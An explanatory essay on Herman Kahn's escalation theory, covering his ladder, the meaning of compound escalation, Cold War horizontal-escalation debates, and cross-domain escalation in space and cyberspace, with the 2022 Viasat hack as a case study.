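# Herman Kahn's compound escalation and cross-domain escalation in AI competition

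## Kahn's three ways to escalate a conflict

The American strategist Herman Kahn (1922–1983) described three ways a government can escalate a limited conflict. It can fight more intensely, spread the same fight over more territory, or open another confrontation while the first continues, either in a different theatre or against an ally or client of its opponent. Kahn's term for the third way is compound escalation. Strategists have since applied these terms to cyberspace, space and the rivalry between states over advanced artificial intelligence. In these cases, a state may respond to an act in one domain (a setting in which forces operate, such as sea, air, space or cyberspace) with an act in another, and it is not obvious whether the response is escalation at all or, if it is, which of Kahn's three kinds it would be.

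Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, and then at the Hudson Institute, a think tank he helped to found. By 1965 he was notorious enough for *The New York Review of Books* to liken him to Dr. Strangelove. His book *On Escalation*, published that year, grew out of briefings to military and civilian experts, and he revised it after a trip to Vietnam, according to the publisher's summary. A Hudson Institute digest of his writings describes the book as an account for lay readers of how the superpowers might bargain by threat and response in an intense crisis. Rosenblatt (1965), in *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract*, compared thinking about nuclear war to staring at the sun, and Kahn's metaphors and models to smoked glass.

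The problem went back to January 1954, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would reinforce local defences with "massive retaliatory power". *Dancing with the Bear* (Morgan, 2012) recounts that critics asked almost at once whether Moscow, which had nuclear weapons of its own, would believe that the United States would answer a conventional invasion with a nuclear attack. If the threat of all-out war is hard to believe, a government needs to know what else it could do and what its opponent might do next. Much of Kahn's book lists those steps.

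### Escalation, thresholds and the agreed battle

Kahn defined escalation as "an increase in the level of conflict in international crisis situations", which is broad enough to include every additional shell fired. A narrower definition counts an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope as escalation only if it crosses a threshold, a limit whose crossing at least one party sees as changing the character of the conflict. Germany crossed a threshold when it introduced poison gas in the First World War, but neither side saw much further escalation when the Allies replied with gas.

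Thresholds depend on what the parties believe, and some are far firmer than others. Kahn thought the line between using and not using nuclear weapons was the firmest, because it was easy to define, low on the scale of violence and "so ratified by emotion". He also advised each side to preserve existing thresholds, since a broken convention is hard to restore.

Kahn called the limits that both sides observe, whether or not they have stated them, the "agreed battle", a phrase he took from his Hudson colleague Max Singer. Two armies may kill thousands of each other's soldiers and still keep to an agreed battle in which neither uses nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Kahn held that limited war is artificial almost by definition, and that the more artificial its limits, the clearer they are to both sides.

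A state can leave the agreed battle without meaning to. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) point out in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* that Kahn concentrated on deliberate escalation. He also described catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes two others into fighting. Later analysts added inadvertent and accidental escalation.

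Escalation is deliberate when a party knowingly crosses a threshold. Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break a stalemate, but Britain fought on and the United States entered the war much sooner than Germany had expected. Escalation is inadvertent when a party acts deliberately but does not realize that the act crosses the other side's threshold. When United Nations forces drove north into North Korea in 1950, Washington considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but China sent in its army. Historians long placed China's threshold near the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, but Chinese records suggest that it was the 38th parallel, far to the south. Escalation is accidental when it follows from an event that nobody in command intended. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin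 the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Each mechanism calls for a different remedy. A threat may deter an opponent who is considering deliberate escalation, but not one who does not realize that an action would escalate the conflict. That opponent needs to know where the thresholds are. Tight command of one's own forces helps prevent accidents.

### The three ways

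Kahn starts from a limited conflict, or agreed battle, and asks how one side could increase its efforts or threaten to (*On Escalation*, pages 4 to 6). His three ways are "increasing intensity", "widening the area" and "compounding". Fischerkeller and Harknett keep these labels and summarise the rest.

Increasing intensity means doing more of what one is already doing, by using more equipment, bringing in new equipment, or attacking new targets such as the enemy's logistics. At the extreme, it includes using nuclear weapons and attacking cities. Widening the area means expanding the conflict geographically. Fischerkeller and Harknett summarize compounding as extending the conflict to allies or clients.

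If two states are fighting over a border province with conventional forces, either can escalate in three ways. It can increase intensity by doubling its artillery fire or starting to bomb supply depots. It can widen the area by pushing the same ground war into the neighbouring province. Or it can compound the escalation by attacking a garrison that belongs to its opponent's ally on another continent. These examples are easy to classify, but later writers disagree about where compounding begins and ends.

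Fischerkeller and Harknett add that Kahn assumed the other side would see any of the three as escalatory. That was a reasonable assumption for two nuclear powers in an acute crisis, but it skips the test required by the tighter definition, which is whether anyone sees the act as crossing a threshold. If a state moves into a new theatre where its opponent recognises no such threshold, that is compound escalation in Kahn's sense but may not be escalation under the tighter definition.

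### The ladder and its thirteenth rung

Kahn arranged 44 steps on a ladder to show how far a conflict might go. Ordinary Cold War disagreement is below the ladder, and the aftermath of war is above it. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* transcribes the rungs, which fall into seven groups. Kahn used "central" war to mean war in which the main powers strike at each other's homelands.

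| Group | Rungs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis maneuvering | 1–3 | Governments make gestures and solemn declarations, and talk of crisis without quite convincing anyone |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Positions harden; shows of force, mobilisation, harassment and military confrontations follow |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Many people come to believe that nuclear war may really happen; large conventional war is possible |
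| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | A side makes very limited, deliberate use of nuclear weapons |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Attacks reach the enemy's homeland, mostly to make a point |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Each side attacks mainly the other's forces and, at most rungs, tries to limit harm to civilians |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Cities become targets, up to uncontrolled "spasm" war |

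Kahn also compared the scheme to a department store with seven floors, each offering a decision-maker several options of varying intensity. Many of the options are nuclear, and the historian Lawrence Freedman, whom *Prospect* cites, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons after their first use at Rung 15. Most rungs increase the intensity of the conflict, and compounding appears by name only once, at Rung 13.

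Rung 13, "Large Compound Escalation", is between a large conventional war (Rung 12) and a declaration of limited conventional war (Rung 14). Kahn presents it as a way to reach a high overall level of escalation while keeping each separate act fairly low on the ladder. A state does this by retaliating or escalating "in a completely different theater" when the primary crisis is already fairly intense. Kahn adds that the effect may be especially strong if the second theater is "sensitive or potentially vital".

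Suppose two powers are fighting a large undeclared war over a peninsula, with heavy casualties but no nuclear weapons, which puts them at Rung 12. One of them then sends agents to sabotage fuel depots in a distant country that hosts its opponent's navy, and denies all knowledge of it. Kahn put such violence, which is more or less illegal and often clandestine, at Rung 8, "Harassing Acts of Violence". In peacetime the sabotage would amount to no more than a traditional crisis, but alongside the war on the peninsula it raises the whole confrontation to Rung 13.

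Kahn did not calculate that number from the rungs of the two acts. Adding 12 and 8 gives 20, which on his ladder is a "peaceful" worldwide embargo. Averaging them gives 10, a provocative break in diplomatic relations. Taking the higher gives 12, which ignores the sabotage. A more complex formula would not help, because the ladder is an ordinal scale, which ranks the steps without specifying the distances between them. Renumbering the rungs 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on would keep Kahn's order but change the result of every sum. His placement of Rung 13 means only that the combination ranks above a large conventional war alone. The ladder does not settle whether a mere show of force in the second theatre would be enough, or whether three small acts in three theatres outweigh one larger act in one. *When the Fighting Has to Stop*, a 1967 review essay, criticized Kahn for coining the term and then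 saying little about what was peculiar to it.

Kahn had criteria for judging such a case, though not a formula. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) lists eight factors that he thought governed the degree of escalation. Three are the damage an act does, the effort it takes and the precedents it breaks. Another three concern how the act looks, including how provocative it is, how much resolve or recklessness it shows, and what threat it conveys. The last two are how close all-out war seems and the likelihood of "eruption", a sudden jump to it. Sabotage in a quiet port does little damage and takes little effort, but it may be highly provocative and break a major precedent, especially if the port matters a great deal to somebody. These factors explain better than the rung numbers why a Rung 8 act can carry a conflict past Rung 12.

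It also suggests why a government might like the tactic. If an opponent responds only to the sabotage, the larger pressure stays in place, but if it responds to the combined pressure in the second theatre, it will look like the party that escalated there.

### Two classes of strategy

Kahn argued on page 7 that each side in a limited conflict has two basic classes of strategy. It can use the features of the present level of conflict to gain an advantage, in practice by trying to win inside the agreed battle with better local forces or tactics. Or it can exploit the risk that the fighting will go beyond the agreed limits. Fischerkeller and Harknett report that Kahn counted deterrence strategies in this second class.

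In a typical limited conflict, either side could usually win by trying harder, provided the other did not match the increase. Kahn thought governments usually hold back because they fear the other side will react or overreact, and rarely because of the burden of the extra effort. This fear is what makes the risk useful. He therefore described escalation as a "competition in risk-taking", in which a government with weaker forces may still prevail if it can better bear the danger. The same reasoning led to his interest in what he called the "rationality of irrationality", the idea that a leader can gain a rational advantage from irrational conduct, or merely from the other side's expectation of it.

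Escalation dominance combines the two classes. A side has it when it can escalate to its opponent's disadvantage and the opponent cannot do the same in return. Such a side does well at the present level of conflict and has less to fear from the next. In *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, Kahn (1963) objected to strategies that relied mostly on the mere ability to retaliate, partly because they gave weak support to escalation dominance, above all against an unorthodox opponent.

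Compounding can serve either class of strategy. A state may open a second theatre because it is stronger there and expects to take something worth trading. It may also do so to show that it no longer feels bound by the old limits, in which case the choice of theatre matters less than the alarm it causes. An opponent often cannot tell from the first shots which purpose the state has.

### Objections to the ladder

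The most common complaint about Kahn's ladder is that it has one dimension while conflicts have several. For example, it cannot rank the first conventional bombing of a city against the first gas attack on an army, because it has no rung for the use of chemical weapons without nuclear ones. Actual wars also take the rungs out of order. The Georgetown Security Studies Review applied the ladder to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, placing the earlier violence in the Donbas at Rung 8 and the invasion itself at Rung 12. Kyiv broke off diplomatic relations, which is Rung 10, only on the day the invasion began, apparently because it did not want to give Moscow a pretext to invade.

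This would not have embarrassed Kahn much, because he recognized the ladder's limits himself. On page 37 of *On Escalation*, he calls it a methodological device that gives the strategist a convenient list of options. He says it indicates that many fairly continuous paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war, and that nobody has to follow any of them to the end. The contents list of the 2017 edition shows that he later devotes all of chapter 11 to "Defects of the Escalation-Ladder Metaphor". The ladder still works as a checklist in the Ukrainian case, but not as a scale for measuring escalation, which is how people tend to use it when they say that a crisis has "reached" a certain rung.

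The disagreement over order is more damaging, because it concerns the definition of escalation itself. Two governments may rank the same steps differently without knowing it. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target for purely operational reasons. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles in that war before, saw this as a major escalation. Kahn conceded that the escalatory character of a diplomatic break is "difficult to estimate a priori", because so much depends on the circumstances. He also said that exemplary attacks on population, which he put at Rung 29, would probably stand much higher in a crisis of the mid-1960s. If the order can change with the circumstances and the decade, it can also differ between two governments. Compound escalation is especially vulnerable to such differences, because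 its level depends on how much the second theatre matters and to whom.

The ladder metaphor also fits inadvertent and accidental escalation poorly, because climbing a ladder takes effort and intent. Some later analysts therefore prefer the image of a climber crossing a steep mountainside, where a slip carries the climber towards the worst outcome at the bottom. *War's Logic* (2021) judges that Kahn argued "largely in vain" for escalation as a bargaining process with orderly steps. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* takes a middle position: chance and opponents' choices make escalation more slippery in some places than a model predicts, and more rigid in others. Its example is the 2022 proposal for a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Supporters presented it as a humanitarian measure without substantial risk, but NATO leaders thought escalation would be hard to control once aircraft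 came under fire.

Kahn's notion of eruption allows for conflicts that escalate through a sudden loss of control as well as through careful steps. He also saw de-escalation as different from escalation, writing that one aggressive party is enough to start a quarrel but it usually takes two to make an agreement. He thought de-escalation could also serve a hostile purpose. By his account, Hitler deliberately avoided provoking the British after the Battle of France in 1940 because he hoped to weaken their will to continue the war.

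## What counts as compound escalation

Later writers have interpreted Kahn's idea of compound escalation in three ways. The first is that a state opens a separate confrontation in another theatre. The second is that it extends the conflict to its opponent's allies or clients. The third is that it combines Kahn's other two ways of escalating, making the conflict more intense and spreading it geographically at the same time. If the third is correct, Kahn described only two distinct kinds of escalation.

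### Three readings of Kahn

The "other theatre" account is based on Kahn's description of Rung 13, where the escalator acts in a different theatre. But the rung is called "Large Compound Escalation", and in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's transcription Kahn introduces it as "one way" to reach a high overall level of escalation. The passage may therefore describe a prominent example of compound escalation rather than define the term.

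The account based on allies relies on Fischerkeller and Harknett's summary of the opening pages of *On Escalation*. A footnote in the same paper uses the phrase "allies and others", which is broader than "allies or clients" and could include a neutral state.

The "mixture" account comes from a footnote in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study that Forrest Morgan and four colleagues at RAND wrote for the US Air Force. They cite the same pages of Kahn and describe compounding as escalation "that is both vertical and horizontal", meaning more intense and geographically wider. Fischerkeller and Harknett write that this "appears to have been an error".

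They are probably right. Sabotage in a distant port during a large war is milder than the war itself, so it is not vertical escalation, yet Kahn counts such a combination as compound at Rung 13. Conversely, an army that brings in heavier guns and pushes into the next province has escalated both vertically and horizontally, but it is still fighting one war in one place. Morgan and his colleagues may have been thinking of the conflict as a whole, which does become more intense and more widespread when a second front opens. Their gloss would then fairly describe what compounding often produces, but it would be a poor test for it.

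Kahn's wording also separates compounding from widening the area. Fitzsimmons (2019), in *Horizontal Escalation*, quotes Kahn's second way to escalate as "widening the local area of conflict". If widening is local, an attack on the other side of the world doesn't count as widening and fits most naturally under compounding.

The accounts based on theatres and on allies are compatible, and each covers cases that the other misses. Kahn's text supports both, so compound escalation is best read broadly, to mean that a state adds another confrontation to the one under way, whether in a new place or with a new party.

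Two other rungs help show what does not count as compound escalation. Rung 8 already includes clandestine violence against an opponent's "allies and friends", so an attack on an ally is compound only if it involves another conflict. At Rung 4, a government may link several issues to make the other side doubt that it will back down. Announcing that it will settle two disputes together or not at all is a Rung 4 step, and the escalation becomes compound when the government acts in the second dispute.

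An invented crisis shows where the readings differ. Suppose state A is at war with state B over an island. A's aircraft are bombing B's garrison there and the boats that supply it. B's ally C lies across a narrow strait, in the same theatre, and has stayed out of the war. A and B also dispute a mountain border thousands of kilometres away.

| A's next act | Separate confrontation in another theatre? | Extension to an ally or client? | More intense and wider at once? |
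|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles its raids on the garrison | No | No | No, only more intense |
| Starts hitting supply boats in the adjacent waters too | No | No | No, only wider |
| Bombs a port in C | No, C is in the same theatre | Yes | Yes if a port is a new kind of target; otherwise only wider |
| Moves troops up to the mountain border | Yes | No | No, wider but milder than the bombing |

The heavier raids and the strikes on more boats are not compound under any of the three readings. But if A used a new type of missile in the adjacent waters, the last column would change to "yes", even though no new confrontation had begun. The bombing of C and the troop movement each add a confrontation, but no single column reliably identifies both.

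The troop movement may still not be escalation in the narrower sense, for instance if both armies move troops along that border every spring and B doesn't see the movement as crossing a threshold.

### Vertical, horizontal and political escalation

Strategists now speak more often of vertical and horizontal escalation than of Kahn's three ways to escalate. In RAND's 2008 study, by Morgan and his colleagues, vertical escalation includes using new types of weapons, attacking new types of targets, attacking more often and attacking more targets. Horizontal escalation includes attacking targets or using bases in new places, ending a sanctuary and violating a country's neutrality. The study adds a political dimension for escalation that fits neither label well. A government escalates politically when, for example, it adopts more extreme war aims or relaxes the rules that protect civilians.

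This scheme has no separate category for compounding. Most of it now falls under "horizontal" escalation, a term whose meaning has broadened. Fischerkeller and Harknett report that Martin Libicki, in a 2012 RAND study of crises in cyberspace, used "horizontal" to describe uninvolved parties successively joining a war on one or both sides. They observe that this matches their understanding of compounding. The match is close but imperfect, because a third state can join a war unprompted, while Kahn was describing an action by the escalator.

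In *Escalation trap visible in Gulf conflict*, Pape (2026) uses "horizontal" for geographic expansion through attacks on "assets, infrastructure, or partners" that a stronger power must defend. The term covers both a strike on a neighbouring province, which Kahn would have called widening, and a strike on a distant ally, which he would have called compounding.

Morgan and his colleagues would not worry much about where to draw these lines, because they think many acts belong to more than one category. The Doolittle Raid of 1942, in which American bombers struck Tokyo, a previously untouched capital, could reasonably count as vertical escalation, horizontal escalation or both. A blockade of an enemy's homeland during a limited regional war could count as escalation on all three dimensions. They therefore treat the dimensions as axes, and an act can have a position on each.

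They also argue that a label usually explains little about an act, even when it is easy to apply. They think it is more useful for policy to ask about the mechanism of escalation (deliberate, inadvertent or accidental) and the motive behind the act. RAND's later study, *Understanding Escalation* (2025), likewise treats motive as the more fundamental distinction. Some states escalate for a direct benefit. Germany, for example, invaded Belgium in 1914 to outflank the French army. Others escalate mainly to send a message, as the United States did when it stepped up its bombing of North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder. Operational problems muddled that message, and the threatened damage was not enough to deter Hanoi.

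This is a fair criticism of classification for its own sake. To decide how to respond to the bombing of C's port, B needs to know whether A wanted to disable the port or frighten B, and classifying the attack as compound doesn't settle that. But the distinction has some use, because a further confrontation has its own stakes and thresholds and sometimes involves another government. C may keep fighting after A and B have settled their quarrel over the island, a problem that heavier raids on the garrison would not create.

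### Whether compounding can coerce

The US government seriously considered compounding around 1980, under the name "horizontal escalation". According to Morgan and his colleagues, the Reagan administration suggested answering a Warsaw Pact attack on Western Europe by attacking the Soviets or their allies in regions where American conventional forces were clearly superior, such as Cuba or the Far East. The idea appealed because it would give Washington an alternative to using nuclear weapons in Europe.

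Fitzsimmons associates the idea mainly with the Persian Gulf and traces it to the last years of the Carter administration. After the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, officials feared a Soviet move into Iran. In a top secret 1980 paper, the Pentagon examined ten possible responses elsewhere, including strikes on Cuba, naval blockades and support for insurgents in Soviet client states. A worthwhile option had to change Moscow's calculations, gain something to bargain with or draw Soviet forces away from Iran.

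Some participants assumed that the United States could not defend Iran directly, and they preferred the risks of acting elsewhere to accepting Soviet control or resorting to nuclear weapons. Those who saw acting elsewhere as an addition to a direct defence were more sceptical. Walter Slocombe, a senior policy official, wrote that the feasible options, such as striking Cuba, "aren't significant enough" to affect Soviet behaviour in Iran, and that the significant ones, such as a Chinese attack on the Soviet Union, were not feasible enough to rely on.

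The Reagan administration was keener. In its 1982 report to Congress, the Defense Department wrote that the United States "might carry the war to other arenas" and counted that prospect as part of the deterrent. The idea also became one reason for expanding the Navy. Officials stopped mentioning it after the administration's first few years, and no occasion to try it arose.

Joshua Epstein published the best-known critique, "Horizontal Escalation: Sour Notes of a Recurrent Theme", in *International Security* in the winter of 1983–84. As Fitzsimmons summarises it, Epstein said that an attack in a second theatre might punish the aggressor, seize a "hostage" to trade in a settlement, acquire something valuable as compensation, or tie down enemy forces. Epstein concluded that the strategy was neither clear nor credible.

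Compounding can make an opponent stop only if the opponent cares enough about its stake in the second theatre to give up what it is gaining in the first. The escalator must also be stronger in the second theatre. Finally, the opponent must have no effective response that it is willing to make, since, as Kahn noted, a side gains nothing by raising its efforts if the other side cancels out the increase.

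#### How much the second stake is worth

Epstein concentrated on the value of the target. If Moscow valued a victory in Europe at 100 and Cuba at 10, the certain loss of Cuba would still leave it 90 ahead, and Washington could trade a captured Cuba for a concession worth at most 10. The numbers are invented, but Pentagon planners considering Iran in 1980 had likewise found no response against Soviet interests that would clearly equal what Moscow could expect to gain. Epstein added that Washington would be unsure of Moscow's valuations even in peacetime, and that they would change in a war.

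Acquiring something as compensation partly avoids the objection, because it depends on what the escalator values, but it doesn't help the ally under attack.

Fitzsimmons is sceptical of the strategy overall, but he offers two replies. The first is that the aggressor also faces uncertainty. Before attacking, it cannot be confident that its opponent will leave its distant interests alone, and a threat to them may matter when the decision is close. If Moscow expected a net gain of only 5 from an attack, a further expected loss of 10 would be enough to deter it. This reply works better for deterrence than for compelling an aggressor to withdraw, because a government that has already invaded has probably accepted such losses in advance.

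His second reply is that an attack elsewhere can show resolve. If Russia had seized part of the Baltic states and NATO had not yet counterattacked, a strike in another theatre might persuade Moscow that NATO was willing to take serious risks to get the territory back. The value of the target would then matter less. However, Fitzsimmons notes that the Baltic states could see an attack on Crimea as a way for the alliance to avoid confronting Russia on their territory.

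#### Strength in the second theatre

A global naval power can usually find a theatre where it is stronger than its opponent, but Epstein objected that forces sent to a peripheral theatre are unavailable in the central one. Reagan's classified National Security Strategy of 1982 acknowledged the same problem.

Defenders can reply that some forces would serve both purposes. Under the Navy's maritime strategy of the 1980s, the fleet was meant to be able to attack Soviet ships and land targets around the world, wherever the Soviet attack had begun. This reply is good for ships already in the right place but weaker for scarce munitions. Fitzsimmons points out that strikes on bases in Russia's Far East would use up long-range cruise missiles that the United States would also want for fighting in Europe and deterring China.

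#### The opponent's answer

An opponent that is weak in the second theatre may be strong in a third. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American leaders had to think about Berlin as well as the Caribbean. Costlow (2025), in *Deterring Opportunistic Aggression During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, treats the crisis as an attempt to deter an opponent in one theatre while close to war with it in another. An opponent can also respond by escalating vertically, in the worst case with nuclear weapons.

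Fitzsimmons replies by comparing these risks with those of a more direct response, rather than with those of doing nothing. In a Baltic war, NATO would probably have to attack missile and air-defence forces on Russian territory, which would also be dangerous. This is a reasonable defence of compounding as a substitute for direct attack, but a weaker one if a government plans to do both, because the risks then add up.

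#### Four options in a Baltic war

The conditions also conflict, because the more an opponent values a target, the more likely it is to respond violently to an attack on it. Fitzsimmons tested four options against a hypothetical Russian seizure of Baltic territory, based on the situation in 2019.

NATO could have struck Russian forces in Syria fairly easily and with modest risk, but Russia had far less at stake there than in the Baltic. Stopping Russian shipping looked more promising, because more than 80 per cent of Russia's crude oil exports went by sea. But a blockade works slowly, and a Baltic war would already have disrupted much of that trade. Strikes on Russia's Far Eastern bases would have hit Russian soil, but Moscow would probably have accepted the risk of losses there before it invaded. Only seizing Crimea would have threatened something of comparable value to Russia. But it was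 also most likely to provoke further escalation, including nuclear use, and would have required an effort on the scale of a direct counteroffensive in the Baltic.

Fitzsimmons concludes that the drawbacks and risks of such attacks would usually outweigh the benefits, but he still recommends planning for them, partly because visible planning might deter an adversary. On this evidence, threatening compound escalation before a war is more useful than carrying it out during one, and it is a poor substitute for being able to defend the place under attack.

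All these examples concern a strong state looking for a place to use its strength, but Pape's account of the Gulf conflict in March 2026 concerns a weaker state. Iran could not match American forces, but oil shipping had almost stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, which carries 20 per cent of the world's oil. Iran could also activate proxy groups or attack American partners across the region. In Kahn's terms, the attacks on shipping just off Iran's coast are closer to widening the area, while attacks on distant partners would be compound escalation.

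The case suggests that the condition about strength is too strict. A state does not need to be stronger in the second theatre if it can do damage there that its opponent cannot easily prevent. But such damage does not necessarily coerce the opponent, and Pape expected a widening conflict that neither side fully controlled.

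## Escalation across cyberspace and space

In Kahn's compound escalation, the second theatre was another geographic area. Strategists now also worry that a state will respond in another domain, for instance by jamming satellites during a naval war. Cross-domain escalation is an escalatory act that takes place, or has effects, in a domain other than the one where the parties have been fighting. Peczeli (2025) counts moves to another theatre and moves to another domain as horizontal escalation. But an attack on a distant coast leaves the fighting in the first theatre much as it was, while an attack on a satellite may matter mainly because ships in the first theatre depend on it.

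### Domains and thresholds

Manzo's *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations* (2011) gives two definitions of a cross-domain attack. The first depends on whether the attacker's platform and the target are in different domains. A missile fired from the ground at a satellite crosses domains, but a manoeuvrable satellite that rams another satellite does not. The second depends on where the attacker wants the consequences to occur. Under this definition, both attacks cross from space to sea if their purpose is to blind a fleet.

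On either definition, crossing domains is neither sufficient nor necessary for escalation. Aircraft routinely attack ships and ground forces, and Manzo does not consider an air attack on a fleet inherently more dangerous than a naval one. An army that fires a nuclear shell at another army escalates without leaving land, because it crosses the threshold Kahn considered the firmest.

Space and cyberspace pose a different problem because states have little shared sense of what counts as a large or small step there. Manzo says that during the Cold War states generally accepted a ladder from conventional to chemical and biological to nuclear weapons. They also understood that a side could escalate a conventional war by expanding the area of fighting, attacking a broader set of targets or using more violence. They have much less experience of war in space and cyberspace, and experts are less certain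 what an attack there would do.

This makes threats harder to believe. Manzo borrows from the strategist Thomas Schelling the idea that a threatened response is more credible when it has an obvious connection to the offence. For example, Washington might threaten to answer attacks on its reconnaissance satellites by striking the attacker's air defences. American planners would reason that without the satellites they would need to send reconnaissance aircraft, which could not get through unless the air defences were gone. The other government might see only bombs on its territory in return for some jamming. If so, it would probably not believe the threat beforehand and would see the strikes as arbitrary escalation afterwards.

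Manzo therefore proposes judging attacks by their real-world effects, in the domain of the attack and elsewhere. Cyber and counterspace attacks range, in his words, from a "tap on the shoulder" to a "fist in the face", so a conflict's spread to a new domain is weak evidence of how serious it is.

### A crisis between the United States and China

Manzo applies the idea to a hypothetical crisis in which China dazzles American satellites with lasers or jams them before any shooting has begun. The United States responds with a cyberattack that scrambles the data China uses to track objects in space. One could call this response proportionate, because it affects only systems that China is already using against American satellites and physically destroys nothing, or escalatory, because it opens a new domain to reprisals. Chinese officials might not distinguish an attack on military networks from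 one on the networks that support domestic security, and could therefore see a limited reply as a threat to the regime.

If China physically destroys a satellite, the choice becomes harder. Another cyberattack on the tracking system might protect the remaining satellites but look weak. Striking the anti-satellite weapons would match the violence of the Chinese attack, but it could mean bombing mainland China. Destroying a Chinese satellite looks like an exact match, but China would lose less if its forces rely less on satellites than American forces do.

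Once a conventional war is under way, both sides may expect attacks on military satellites. But the same attack during a crisis could start a war, because each side fears being blinded by a first strike.

The effects test improves on counting domains, but it does not establish how severe blinding a satellite is compared with bombing a radar. Manzo accepts that governments may disagree about the severity of an attack that breaks nothing, and that the effects may be too hard to predict. A commander who has just lost contact with a satellite may also have to respond before anyone knows what else has failed.

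### One satellite and Kahn's three ways

An attack on a satellite can fit more than one of Kahn's categories, and the satellite's location in orbit does little to determine which one applies. Suppose that in the hypothetical war between A and B over an island, A is the first to disable a satellite, and B's ally C has not yet joined the fighting.

| Satellite | More intense? | Wider? | Compound? |
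|---|---|---|---|
| B's, used only by the island garrison | Yes, a new kind of target | No | No |
| B's, used by the garrison and by civilians across B | Yes | Yes, in its effects | No |
| C's, used by the garrison and by banks in C | Yes | Yes, in its effects | Yes, A has attacked B's ally |
| B's, used to detect nuclear attack | Yes, possibly far more | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

When A disables C's satellite, it escalates in all three of Kahn's ways at once. It attacks a new kind of target, spreads the effects to another country and gives C its own quarrel with A. B's early-warning satellite may be the most dangerous target, even though attacking it brings in no other party, because B could conclude that A is preparing a nuclear strike. To judge an attack on a satellite, B needs to know who owns it and what depends on it, and A may not know all of this when it chooses the target.

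### The Viasat attack

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network belonging to the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruders got into the network's management system through a misconfigured remote-access device. They then sent commands that overwrote data in the memory of customers' modems. The attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

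In The Record's later report, *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, officials from Viasat and the US National Security Agency traced the 23 February intrusion to a management centre in Turin. They said it took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline and that the hackers also flooded the network with requests to hinder recovery. The disruption affected 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

Viasat found no evidence that the hackers had impaired the KA-SAT satellite itself or its supporting ground infrastructure. They attacked computers from computers, so by Manzo's platform definition they crossed no domain. But American and European officials said the attack was meant to weaken communications within Ukraine's government and military, so by the effects definition it crossed into the war on land.

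The attack's damage to Ukraine's forces is less certain than its aim. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) records a loss of military communications at the start of the war. Viasat reported that government users whose service it managed directly were unaffected, but military users could still have lost service through the consumer network. Neither account gives the units affected or the length of the disruption.

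The Viasat hack did little to escalate the war between Russia and Ukraine, because the invasion had already crossed a far more important threshold. But the hackers also used a management centre in Italy and cut off customers in countries that were not fighting. If those governments had treated this as an attack on themselves, Russia would have compounded the conflict, whether or not it meant to.

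The United States and European countries did not respond with force. They publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, almost eleven weeks after the attack, and imposed sanctions that week. An NSA official said that the sanctions resulted from the attribution, although the governments had not explicitly tied them to the hack. NATO has declared that a cyberattack could trigger its collective defence clause, but the European Leadership Network sees little sign that the alliance is seriously discussing where the threshold lies. The mild response is consistent with the effects test, since the harm outside Ukraine was limited, but it is also consistent with a strong wish to avoid war with Russia. A single case is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

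### Counting systems and actors

Fischerkeller and Harknett had already proposed a way to classify such operations in 2018. They note that computer networks keep rivals in constant contact, which gives states continual opportunities to steal data or weaken an opponent. States nevertheless have reasons to keep the effects less severe than those of an armed attack. If they went further, the victim could invoke self-defence under the UN Charter and respond with conventional weapons. A destructive cyber war would also probably be long and expensive, with few lasting gains. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the resulting pattern "agreed competition", after Kahn's agreed battle.

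Fischerkeller and Harknett adapt Kahn's three ways of escalating to cyberspace. Because territory means little in a network, they measure widening by the number of systems affected and compounding by the number of other actors whose systems an operation uses or targets. A spy who moves from 100 computers in a ministry to 1,000 has widened the operation. If the spy routes it through a university in another country, or goes on to break into a foreign contractor, the operation is also compound. They see both widening and compounding in China's theft of data on American military aircraft from contractors and agencies inside and outside the United States.

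For Fischerkeller and Harknett, intensification means more frequent, longer, more damaging or more visible effects, and may include carrying cyber operations into other domains. Only intensification can produce escalation, and it does so once it causes physical damage. The 2007 attacks on Estonian websites rose from 1,000 on the first day to 2,000 an hour on the second and continued for 23 days, but Fischerkeller and Harknett count them as intensification that did not breach the ceiling. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, breached it.

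By these measures, the Viasat attack involved a great deal of widening and compounding. It is less clear whether the attack was escalation by itself. Viasat found no damage to the modems' physical components and said a factory reset could restore them, though The Record reports that thousands never worked again.

Fischerkeller and Harknett use the scheme to defend persistent engagement, US Cyber Command's policy of continually contesting rivals' operations. They argue that widening and compounding are ordinary moves within agreed competition, so more of them need not lead to spiraling escalation. They add that the parties returned to ordinary competition in the cases they examined that involved physical damage.

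Part of this conclusion follows from Fischerkeller and Harknett's definitions. If escalation means rising above the level of armed attack, nothing below that level can be escalation. But a threshold exists wherever at least one party sees one, and a government may set its threshold lower, perhaps at interference with elections or entry into nuclear command systems. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect rivals to learn each other's rules through repeated contact. That may work for minor rules, but a state that learns of an important rule by breaking it has escalated inadvertently.

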